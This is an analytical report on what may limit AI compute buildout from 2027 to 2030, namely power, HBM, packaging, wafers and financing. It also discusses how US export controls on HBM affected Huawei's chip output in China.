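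Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how several of these problems can combine. The campus was supposed to run on two gas-fired power plants of its own. Each had to emit less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year to avoid stricter rules, but state regulators found that one could emit up to 521. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use much cleaner fuel cells from Bloom Energy. The cells still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state had already refused to let it cross public land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029.

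The pipeline was to carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, enough to supply about 4.9 gigawatts of heat. At 50 percent efficiency, that would generate 2.4 gigawatts of electricity, enough for 700,000 to 1 million Rubin GPUs. Oracle later issued a force majeure notice, which could protect it from some of the cost of the delay. Bryant says Oracle still appears to owe some payments to the project's financiers.

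### Why expensive power may still be worth buying

Dylan Patel argues that US power supply can grow as fast as AI companies need, partly because they can generate electricity on site and can easily afford it. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an AI-written summary of his March interview, gives figures that help check whether they can afford it. An H100, NVIDIA's main Hopper-generation GPU, costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and the price of a gigawatt of compute is about $10 billion a year.

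The table assumes that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling.

| | One H100, per hour | One gigawatt, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1.40 | $10 billion |
| Electricity included in that cost | $0.11 | $0.7 billion |
| Increase if the electricity price doubles | 8% | 7% |
| Increase if the electricity price quadruples | 24% | 21% |

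A gigawatt of data center capacity that stands idle for a month loses about $830 million in rent. Paying double for its electricity for five years costs an extra $3.5 billion, or just over four months of rent. An operator therefore comes out ahead buying on-site power at twice the grid price if that brings the site online more than about four months sooner. The wait for a grid connection can last five years or longer.

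There may still not be enough turbines. Patrizio reports that sites with on-site or mixed power supplies make up less than 10 percent of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity. Developers have announced about 190 gigawatts since 2024, so close to 95 gigawatts may depend at least partly on private power plants. AI companies can outbid factories and utilities for equipment, so turbine supply limits them less than it otherwise would, but it will limit them more as their share of turbine orders grows.

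Still, power has more substitutes than HBM does. A developer that can't get a large turbine can try small turbines, fuel cells or a site with an old grid connection, whereas a GPU designer has only three HBM makers to choose from. Project Jupiter had money and an alternative technology but no pipeline, so permits may be harder to work around than equipment shortages.

TSMC has also sent its own teams to check construction progress and power supply at US data centres, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026. According to 张's transcript, he said the results were good so far and the cloud companies were well prepared. This is stronger evidence than the assurances Wei had received from cloud companies in January. TSMC is also investing heavily in capacity that would lose much of its value if customers couldn't use the chips. But Wei didn't say how many sites the teams visited, and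 TSMC's largest customers are probably better prepared than the first-time developers who, by BloombergNEF's count, are building almost half of the US pipeline.

### New chips in old buildings, and chips in storage

Operators can also install new accelerators at existing sites by removing old ones, as BloombergNEF suggests. A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 29,000 to 40,000 Rubins. If NVIDIA triples the performance of its GPUs with each two-year generation, a Rubin, two generations later, matches nine H100s, and replacing the H100s with Rubins raises the site's output 3.7- to 5-fold.

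A gigawatt of refitted data center capacity can run as many Rubin chips as a gigawatt of new capacity. Refitting 5 gigawatts would therefore make room for as many new chips as closing about a fifth of the remaining power gap that Morgan Stanley estimates. But Rubin racks need liquid cooling, which many older data halls lack, and a site earns nothing during the refit.

The old chips are also still valuable. At $2 an hour, near the bottom of the range Patel gave in March, 71,000 H100s earn $1.25 billion a year. The Rubins that replace them would earn $1.5 to $2.1 billion a year at October's B200 rent of $6.01 an hour. That would be a small gain for a purchase of several billion dollars, although Rubins should rent for more than B200s. Operators therefore have less reason to refit while a general shortage keeps old GPUs in demand.

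The same shortage reduces the cost of keeping chips in storage. Patel says NVIDIA triples performance every two years while raising prices 1.5 to 2 times, so the price of a unit of computing falls 18 to 29 percent a year. In a well-supplied market, stored chips should lose value at about that rate. Racks worth $3 billion, roughly what Amazon expected to receive each month, would then lose $45 million to $73 million a month in storage.

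GPUs have lost value more slowly than expected. Models that assumed plentiful supply predicted that an H100 would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026, but spot prices in March were at least twice that. The larger cost of storing GPUs is lost rent, about $4,400 a month for a B200. Amazon's managers have said that the company typically buys servers a few months before a data centre opens, so it plans for a short wait.

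These losses may not appear in company accounts, because depreciation normally starts only when equipment goes into service. 卜 reports that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets that aren't yet in use. That total presumably includes unfinished buildings as well as idle chips.

### Money as the limit

Money pays for every input, so it sets a budget for the whole system:

gigawatts added per year = capital spending ÷ cost per gigawatt

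Moody's expects Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to spend about $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027, according to Lichtenberg. At Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, this spending would pay for about 16 gigawatts in 2026 and nearly 20 in 2027 if it all went to AI. Their spending would grow by about 27 percent in 2027, while Goldman expects US capacity additions to double.

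The mismatch grows in 2028. Mills reports that Goldman estimates worldwide spending of $7.6 trillion on computing, data centres and power between 2026 and 2031, or about $1.3 trillion a year. But building 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and filling it with accelerators would cost $2.6 trillion. Both forecasts could be right if much of the new capacity serves ordinary cloud computing, or if operators fill the buildings slowly. Otherwise, companies would run short of money before sites.

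The largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating cash flow on construction and equipment, so further growth depends increasingly on debt. Goldman expects them to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60 percent more than in 2026, and to finance about 35 percent of their capital spending by borrowing. They account for only 40 percent of AI-related borrowing, and many of the other borrowers are financially weaker.

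One CoreWeave data-centre bond carries an interest rate of 9.25 percent, 2.7 percentage points more than similar bonds, Wallstreetcn reported in September. If a developer borrowed the full $50 billion for a gigawatt, the extra 2.7 points would add $1.35 billion a year in interest, nearly twice what a doubling of the electricity price would add.

Some projects need financial backing from a stronger company. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts, much of it for OpenAI, but no data centre in operation. NVIDIA is guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease obligations to support the construction, according to 卜. Construction delays can also cause financial problems. The British company Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract to supply compute to Anthropic, which may be able to cancel without liability if Nscale delivers late.

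Lenders ultimately depend on AI revenue. In March, Patel estimated that Anthropic would need about four gigawatts for serving customers to add $60 billion of revenue. At that ratio, 52 gigawatts would need to generate $780 billion of additional revenue. Jim Covello argued in Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that business customers, AI developers and cloud companies had yet to show returns on their spending. However, Anthropic was adding $4 to $6 billion of revenue a month when Patel spoke, and rising GPU rents suggest that customers still wanted more compute in October.

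A lack of credit and a lack of customers would both slow construction, but they would affect GPU rents differently:

| Sign | Parts or sites are the limit | Credit is the limit | Customers want less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead times for equipment | Stay long | Get shorter | Get shorter |
| GPU rents | Stay high | Stay high | Fall |
| Companies that stop expanding first | Those without power or supply contracts | Those with weak credit | Those with the fewest customers |
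| Cancelled equipment orders | Another buyer takes the place in the queue | Places stay empty | Places stay empty |

In June 2026, queues for electrical equipment were so long that another buyer would take any cancelled slot, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. GPU rents were still high in October, so parts and sites probably limited the industry more than money did. CoreWeave's bond suggests that credit may already constrain some smaller companies. If credit began to limit the whole industry, turbine and transformer makers would probably notice early, because they would have trouble reselling cancelled orders.

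## The candidate limits compared in gigawatts per year

Forecasters count processor wafers, packaging wafers, gigabytes of memory and megawatts of sites. To compare these inputs roughly and see which might run out first, this section converts each supply into the gigawatts of AI compute it could support per year. A gigawatt here means the total power of a site, including cooling. The conversion uses NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which is a reasonable stand-in for 2027 because Patel's interviewer, citing SemiAnalysis, put NVIDIA's share of N3 wafers that year at more than 70 percent.

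### What a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs

NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts gives 400,000 per gigawatt. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, puts 1,152 GPUs in 5 megawatts, or 230,000 per gigawatt. The design reserves 227 kilowatts for each 72-GPU rack, or 3.2 kilowatts per GPU before storage and cooling. NVIDIA's figure allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU for the whole site, so it holds only if racks rarely draw full power at the same time.

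Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that the GPU's own power rating has also risen, from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts.

A middle value is 300,000 GPUs per gigawatt, or 3.3 kilowatts per GPU. The same supply of any chip component would support 30 percent more gigawatts at 230,000 GPUs per gigawatt, and 25 percent fewer at 400,000. This uncertainty affects whether chips or sites look scarcer, but it doesn't change how wafers, packaging and memory rank against each other.

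Each GPU has two compute dies. With 60 dies per wafer, a die yield of 65 percent and a packaging yield of 97 percent:

wafers for GPU dies = 300,000 × 2 ÷ (60 × 0.65 × 0.97) ≈ 16,000

Die yields of 50 to 85 percent, the range Epoch AI uses, give 12,000 to 21,000 wafers.

The rest of the rack needs N3 wafers too. NVIDIA counts 1,296 of its own chips and HBM stacks in a rack, and 864 of them are in the GPU packages, which leaves six other chips per GPU, including the parts of the Vera CPU and the switches. Patel estimates that everything together takes 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt of server power. He adds 20 to 30 percent to that power for cooling and other losses, so his figure is about 44,000 wafers per gigawatt of site power.

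As a partial check, Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that a group of announced AI projects will need 953,000 CoWoS wafers and 652,000 N3 and N2 wafers, or about 1.5 CoWoS wafers for each N3 or N2 wafer. Counting only GPU dies gives a similar ratio, as the packaging calculation below shows, while using Patel's total would give about 0.6. The bank therefore probably left out CPUs and switches. A gigawatt takes 32,000 wafers if those chips need as many as the GPU dies, and 24,000, the low end of the range, if they need half as many.

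For packaging, the main unknown is the size of Rubin's interposer. An early report, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors*, put it at about four lithography exposures. At roughly 830 square millimetres per exposure, the figure that chippub attributes to TSMC, about 14 such squares fit on a wafer. Interposers of five exposures, about the largest TSMC now makes, fit 12 to a wafer, and forecasts for 2027 imply 11. Taking 12:

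CoWoS wafers = 300,000 ÷ (12 × 0.97) ≈ 26,000

Memory is the simplest step, because NVIDIA publishes the amount per GPU:

HBM = 300,000 × 288 gigabytes ÷ 0.97 ≈ 89 million gigabytes

That is about 710 million gigabits, which is consistent with Patel's count of DRAM wafers.

| Needed per gigawatt of site power | Middle value | Range at 300,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers, whole system | 32,000 | 24,000–44,000 |
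| CoWoS wafers, GPUs only | 26,000 | 22,000–29,000 |
| HBM, gigabytes | 89 million | 88–91 million |

### Supply in 2027, 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 400,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 1.6 million a year. SemiAnalysis's figure is 4 percent lower. TSMC had little room to increase output in 2026, so the estimate here is 1.6 million wafers for that year, followed by growth of 20 percent in 2027 and 25 percent in 2028 as new fabs open. AI gets 86 percent of the wafers, the share Chiam and colleagues forecast for 2027. The estimate leaves out N2, which some accelerators will use by 2028, so it is probably too low for that year.

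Morgan Stanley's forecasts of CoWoS capacity have tended to rise. Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025) reports that the bank expected at least 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 100,000. In April its forecast for the end of 2027 was 160,000 to 170,000, but equipment makers have since reported a target of at least 200,000. The low case below uses the bank's April figure, and the high case adds new lines at other packaging companies.

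The HBM estimate for 2027 assumes that DRAM capacity grows 20 percent and that half of the added capacity goes to HBM, which gives 5.6 billion gigabytes. A second estimate divides Goldman Sachs' forecasts of the HBM market by average prices. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports prices of $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 and $3.70 in 2027. This method gives 4.5 billion gigabytes in 2026, close to the 4.4 billion implied by SemiAnalysis's figures, and 6.8 billion in 2027. The top of the 2027 range is 6.8 billion.

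| Supply available for AI | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 1.65 million (1.5–1.8) | 2.1 million (1.7–2.4) |
| CoWoS wafers | 2.0 million (1.8–2.7) | 2.8 million (2.2–4.0) |
| HBM, gigabytes | 5.6 billion (5.0–6.8) | 7.5 billion (6.8–9.0) |

Forecasts of powered sites for 2027 differ by about a factor of two. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) defends SemiAnalysis's forecast of 43 gigawatts, although its headline gives the figure as 50. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed about 25. SemiAnalysis replies that just 40 campuses, most of them more than half finished, will deliver over 24 gigawatts in 2027, and that it tracks several hundred other sites at an advanced stage. If that is right, Gerstner's guess is much too low. But the forecast may include sites for ordinary cloud computing, and it may count only server power, in which case total site power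 would be 20 to 30 percent higher.

Goldman expects the United States to add up to 52 gigawatts in 2028, about half of it not yet started. Patel's October forecast for 2027 put the US share of the world total at about 70 percent, according to 李 in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*. At that share, the world would add between 37 gigawatts in 2028, if none of the unstarted half is built in time, and 74 gigawatts, if all of it is.

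The next table shows each supply divided by the amount a gigawatt needs, rounded to the nearest 5 gigawatts. Ranges are in brackets.

| Input | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | Basis of the 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 50 (35–75) | 65 (40–100) | 95 (45–170) | Extrapolation |
| CoWoS packaging | 75 (60–125) | 110 (75–180) | 155 (90–305) | Extrapolation |
| HBM | 65 (55–75) | 85 (75–100) | 120 (90–170) | Extrapolation |
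| EUV machines | – | – | 150 (75–305) | ASML's announced plan to 2028, no growth afterwards |
| Powered sites expected to open | 45 (25–50) | 55 (35–75) | 80 (45–125) | Extrapolation |

The extrapolated cells assume growth of 20 percent a year after 2028, with a range of 10 to 30 percent. Companies have announced some plants for 2029 and 2030, but rarely with enough detail to add up their output. Because every extrapolated input grows at the same rate, the 2030 column ranks them in the same order as 2028 and doesn't show which input will be scarcest. The EUV figure assumes that AI gets half of all machine time, and its range covers shares from a quarter to all of it.

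Powered sites have the lowest middle value in every year, but the gap between sites and wafers is too small to mean much. In 2027 their ranges overlap from 35 to 50 gigawatts. In 2028 the overlap is larger, and by 2030 all five ranges overlap, so the figures can't be used to rank the inputs. The result is clearest for CoWoS packaging lines, which are unlikely to be the lowest limit in 2027 because their low estimate is above the high estimate for sites.

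That result covers packaging lines but not the substrates under the packages, because there are too few supply figures to add a row for them. 李 reports that in October Patel called substrates one of the most critical constraints. Morgan Stanley's chip analysts also wrote in April that substrates and HBM, not power, were the real limits on TSMC's chip sales. By August, the bank was warning of a large power shortfall in the United States.

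### Why published estimates differ

Patel estimated in March that the industry was adding 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI chips a year, or 24 to 39 including cooling and other losses. Yet Rubin needs 89 million gigabytes of HBM per gigawatt, and at that rate the 4.4 billion gigabytes demanded in 2026 would be enough for 49 gigawatts.

Most of this gap probably comes from the mix of chips. NVIDIA's B300 has the same 288 gigabytes as Rubin but draws less power, so a gigawatt of B300s contains more memory. Some HBM is also in chips that won't be in service until 2027. Dividing 4.4 billion gigabytes by the middle of Patel's range gives about 140 million gigabytes per gigawatt, almost 60 percent more than Rubin needs. If that ratio continued in 2027, HBM would support only 40 gigawatts, slightly less than the capacity of the expected sites. Whether memory or power runs out first in 2027 could therefore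 depend on how quickly Rubin replaces older chips.

A gigawatt is an awkward unit for the same reason. When NVIDIA raises a GPU's power rating, the same wafers and memory count as more gigawatts, even if the GPU does only slightly more work. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of AI power demand by a third in November, and that 60 percent of the reduction for 2030 came from assuming that power per chip would rise more slowly. The firm's forecast of silicon area fell much less.

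Older trends give lower figures for the next two years. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. Its 2025 report on AI in 2030 projected that AI's energy demand would grow about 1.6-fold a year. Applying that rate to the 30 gigawatts gives these additions:

| Year | Addition on Epoch AI's trend | Lowest middle value among the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 29 GW | 45 GW |
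| 2028 | 46 GW | 55 GW |
| 2030 | 118 GW | 80 GW |

The trend already looks too slow, since it implies only 18 gigawatts in 2026, less than Patel's estimate. It still overtakes the supply figures by 2030 because its additions keep growing 60 percent a year, while growth in the extrapolated supply slows to 20 percent. Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts also depends on multiplying each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. For a 2.3-kilowatt Rubin, that would mean 5.8 kilowatts per GPU, well above even Supermicro's 4.3. With that multiplier, the chip supplies in the main table would correspond to about 70 percent more gigawatts.

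Counting chips gives a higher total. DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, which would need 87 gigawatts if all of them were Rubins. But many use much less power than a Rubin. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google alone will take about 6 million TPUs that year. At an average of 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including overhead, the total would be 52 gigawatts, close to the estimate for wafers.

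Spending forecasts imply much less capacity. SemiAnalysis now expects buyers to spend $627 billion on accelerators in 2027, 19 percent less than it forecast 11 days earlier. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt at more than $60 billion, up from about $40 billion in 2024. If accelerators make up half of that cost, $627 billion would equip 21 gigawatts, less than half the capacity of the sites SemiAnalysis expects to open.

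Cheaper chips explain part of the difference. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for the TPU that MediaTek is developing for Google imply a price of about $4,000 per chip, so the same budget buys many more of these than of NVIDIA's GPUs. Operators may also fill new buildings over several years or use some of them for ordinary servers. If these factors explain only a small part of the gap, money will limit additions in 2027 before any input in the table does.

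### Four changes to the assumptions

Changing just one assumption can easily give a different input the lowest figure. The last row uses the higher amount of memory per gigawatt estimated for 2026.

| Change | Lowest in 2027 | Lowest in 2028 | Lowest in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sites, 45 GW | Sites, 55 GW | Sites, 80 GW |
| Memory per GPU doubles | HBM, 30 GW | HBM, 40 GW | HBM, 60 GW |
| A quarter of each year's sites open a year late | Sites, 30 GW | Sites, 55 GW | Sites, 75 GW |
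| DRAM capacity arrives six months early | Sites, 45 GW | Sites, 55 GW | Sites, 80 GW |
| Memory per gigawatt stays at the 2026 level | HBM, 40 GW | HBM and sites about equal, 55 GW | HBM and sites about equal, 75–80 GW |

If memory per GPU doubles, HBM replaces sites as the lowest limit in all three years. If power per GPU stays the same, HBM becomes the lowest limit before memory fully doubles, at about 420 gigabytes per GPU in 2027 and 440 in 2028. A two-die Rubin Ultra with 384 gigabytes would fall just short of both thresholds. NVIDIA's original design, with 512 gigabytes for every two dies, would have easily exceeded them.

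If a quarter of each year's sites slip into the next year, sites remain the lowest limit. The delays have the largest effect in 2027, assuming the sites due in 2026 opened on time. If factories had made enough Rubins for the original schedule, about 3.2 million would be waiting for power at the end of 2027. From 2028 onwards, late sites from the previous year replace most of those that slip into the next, so a constant rate of delay reduces yearly additions only slightly.

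Early DRAM capacity would raise the amount of compute that HBM can support in 2027 from about 65 to 75 gigawatts, but sites would still be the lowest limit, as they were without it. The early capacity would matter more if accelerators kept using as much memory per gigawatt as in 2026. HBM would then support 47 gigawatts instead of 40, and sites, at 43, would replace HBM as the lowest limit.

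## Where to aim controls on AI hardware

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI development can restrict sales of machines, components or finished chips. One common argument is that these restrictions should target the binding constraint. If memory limits how many accelerators a country can make, cutting its memory supply by 10 percent cuts its new compute by 10 percent. Cutting an input the country has in surplus does not reduce its new compute until that input runs short too.

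The earlier invented example has enough wafers for 10 million accelerators, powered sites for 8.5 million and HBM for 8 million. The table shows how many accelerators enter service if a government blocks part of one input's supply.

| Share blocked | HBM | Powered sites | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 million | 7.7 million | 8.0 million |
| 30% | 5.6 million | 6.0 million | 7.0 million |
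| 50% | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | 5.0 million |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 30 percent cut in HBM removes 2.4 million accelerators, while the same cut in wafers removes 1 million. But a complete embargo on any of the three inputs leaves no accelerators, so its effect depends on how long the target needs to find a replacement, regardless of which input is scarcest.

The argument also depends on the government knowing the target's own bottleneck, which may differ from everyone else's. When the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, packaging was the main limit for American chip designers, and Chinese companies were still buying HBM in bulk. The restriction created a shortage in China. A government can therefore restrict an input that isn't scarce, if it can block enough of the supply.

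### Concentration by stage

Few governments can block a large share of anything unless production is concentrated. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) calculates or collects the index for each stage of the AI supply chain. The next table lists his figures beside the rough estimates of how much compute each input could support in 2027.

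| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Compute supported in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | Not estimated (150 GW in 2030) |
| Leading-edge processor wafers | Taiwan, 92% | At least 8,464, by country | 50 GW |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 75 GW |
| HBM | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 | 65 GW |
| Powered sites | No dominant supplier | – | 45 GW |

The wafer index is the square of Taiwan's share. Powered sites may be the scarcest input, but they are also the least concentrated. EUV machines come from a single company but probably won't limit AI compute for several years.

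The two measures differ because scarcity shows which input would hurt the target if a government removed a little of it, while concentration shows how few governments have to agree to remove most of an input. Electricity, for example, is scarce because utilities and regulators are slow, but no foreign government can withhold it from China.

For export controls, concentration by country matters more than concentration by firm. Based on revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for HBM is about 3,900 by company. It rises above 7,000 when SK Hynix and Samsung are counted together as South Korea. The South Korean and US governments could together cut off nearly all HBM.

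### What the December 2024 rule covered

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export controls, set out the HBM restriction in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It explained that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, and that it wanted to slow China's efforts to produce such chips.

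The rule applies to memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, which included all HBM in production at the time. The bureau set the limit per unit of area because chip designers could otherwise get around the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The rule also created a licence exception for some HBM, which may be why The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gives a higher limit of 3.3 for shipments to China.

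Most HBM comes from South Korea, so a ban on American exports alone would have achieved little. The bureau therefore relied on its foreign direct product rules, under which the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools. By default, the bureau denies licences to companies headquartered in China and approves them for foreign companies operating there.

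The restriction doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor. Other rules apply to finished accelerators, based on their processing power.

The bureau also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which it uses to determine which Chinese memory fabs can buy American tools. Memory now counts as advanced if it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A single HBM3 die stores only 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, but the bureau divides the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint, so a stack of eight dies has a density of about 1.3.

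### The stockpile

The bureau announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and required compliance from 31 December. By then, US officials had been signalling the restriction for nine months, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). Chinese companies used the time to buy about 13 million stacks, 7 million of them in the final month. Samsung supplied at least 11.4 million of the 13 million, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

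Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, puts eight stacks in each Ascend 910C, its main accelerator in 2025. The purchases were enough for 1.6 million of these chips, or about two years of production at Huawei's 2025 rate.

More HBM reached China after the deadline. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that it appeared to qualify as packaged memory but buyers in China could easily remove it. Patel and colleagues believe this particular scheme has stopped, because the companies' revenues returned to normal.

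### Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026

Huawei's production rose despite the rule. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The table breaks down the 2026 estimate by memory source. The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents, assuming each Ascend 950 does half the work of an H100.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
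|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower DRAM, not HBM | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about 14 percent of this compute uses Chinese HBM. The largest share comes from the 950PR, which Huawei seems to have designed around the shortage. It has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, so Huawei sells it for prefill, the phase in which a model processes the prompt. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to text generation.

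In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million accelerators in 2026. They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of them, which is close to Epoch AI's later estimate. Their total was too low mainly because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models and didn't expect Huawei to build half its chips with it.

Even 240,000 may be too high a figure for Chinese HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei hadn't named its supplier. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has started limited production of HBM3E, but only 20 to 30 percent of its output works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Chinese production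 is smaller than Epoch AI estimates, either Huawei is making fewer 950DTs or smugglers are supplying more of the memory.

Prices also suggest a severe shortage. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) cites a Reuters report that HBM on China's grey market costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). Memory has become more expensive everywhere, so the controls explain only part of the increase.

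It is harder to estimate how many accelerators Huawei would have made without the controls. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited HBM, Chinese fabs could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17 percent of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce. Huawei's actual output is under 4 percent of NVIDIA's. On these figures, the controls cut Huawei's output by almost four-fifths.

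This is probably an overestimate. Five million 910Cs need 640 million gigabytes of HBM, about 15 percent of world demand in 2026. Huawei would have had to compete with NVIDIA and Google for that memory during a global shortage.

### The gain for American chip designers

The same 640 million gigabytes would be enough for about 7 gigawatts of Rubin systems. In response to the rule, The Next Platform predicted that any HBM China couldn't buy would go to NVIDIA, AMD and other designers, and called this the rule's real benefit. Epoch AI found that four American companies were taking nearly all HBM by late 2025, which the loss of Chinese buyers partly explains.

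But American designers didn't simply take over China's orders, because much of what Samsung sold to China was HBM2E, an older generation that NVIDIA no longer wanted for its best chips. Samsung was also struggling to qualify its newer memory with American customers. The rule freed Samsung's wafers and stacking lines, but the company then had to use them for products those customers would accept.

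Still, there is a good reason to control an input that is scarce worldwide. If HBM limits compute both in China and elsewhere, each gigabyte that China can't buy reduces Chinese compute and adds to another buyer's. If other buyers have spare HBM, the control only reduces China's compute.

### Two readings of the result

Supporters of the controls point out that Huawei's accelerators combined have only about a twenty-fifth of the computing power of NVIDIA's, and that Huawei admits it can't meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). They also cite the 2025 trade talks, in which, according to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, presumably because China needs HBM most.

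Critics can answer that Huawei's output has nearly doubled in a year and that the restrictions have given Chinese suppliers a protected market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that geopolitics and the drive for self-reliance are pushing NVIDIA out. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell NVIDIA's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). CXMT has willing customers in Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, which are both testing its HBM, a product that would find few buyers elsewhere.

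Market share is weak evidence against the HBM rule, because Huawei can lead a market that has far too few chips. The protected market that the rule gives CXMT is a more serious drawback. The controls have probably reduced China's compute substantially for two or three years and given Chinese memory makers a stronger reason to catch up. Whether they are justified depends on how much the United States benefits from those years.

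American policy in late 2026 is also inconsistent. The HBM restriction is still in force, but the Trump administration decided to let China buy NVIDIA's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of HBM. NVIDIA's stock of 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025 contained about 99 million gigabytes of HBM, more than four times the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's estimate for the 950DT. Selling all of them to China would have added about 80 percent to the compute Huawei is producing in 2026. The administration hoped that access to American chips would weaken demand for Huawei's. Tom's Hardware put NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market at zero, so few H200s seem to have reached Chinese buyers.

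The rules on memory makers have gaps too. As of February 2026, CXMT was not on the Entity List, which bars listed companies from buying most American technology without a licence. Grunewald and Akula attribute this largely to Japanese lobbying on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which earns 45 percent of its revenue in China. Wang (2026) reports in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* that CXMT is on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies and is suing to be removed. Stricter end-use rules apply to CXMT's advanced lines, but one analysis cited by Grunewald and Akula suggests it already has enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

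### Lithography controls act slowly and last longer

A government could instead aim at the stage that is hardest to replace, even if it isn't scarce. EUV lithography is the obvious candidate. Export controls already keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to produce their own until after 2030.

SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of Huawei's dies, uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead of EUV, which means more steps and more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process NVIDIA uses for Rubin. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC plans to expand its most advanced lines fivefold in two years. The EUV ban therefore limits the computing power each Chinese wafer yields much more than the number of wafers.

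This limit becomes more important as the memory shortage eases. Epoch AI compares the HBM Huawei can get from Chinese makers with NVIDIA's supply, and the computing each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's advantage in usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| NVIDIA's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Almost 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Combined advantage | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

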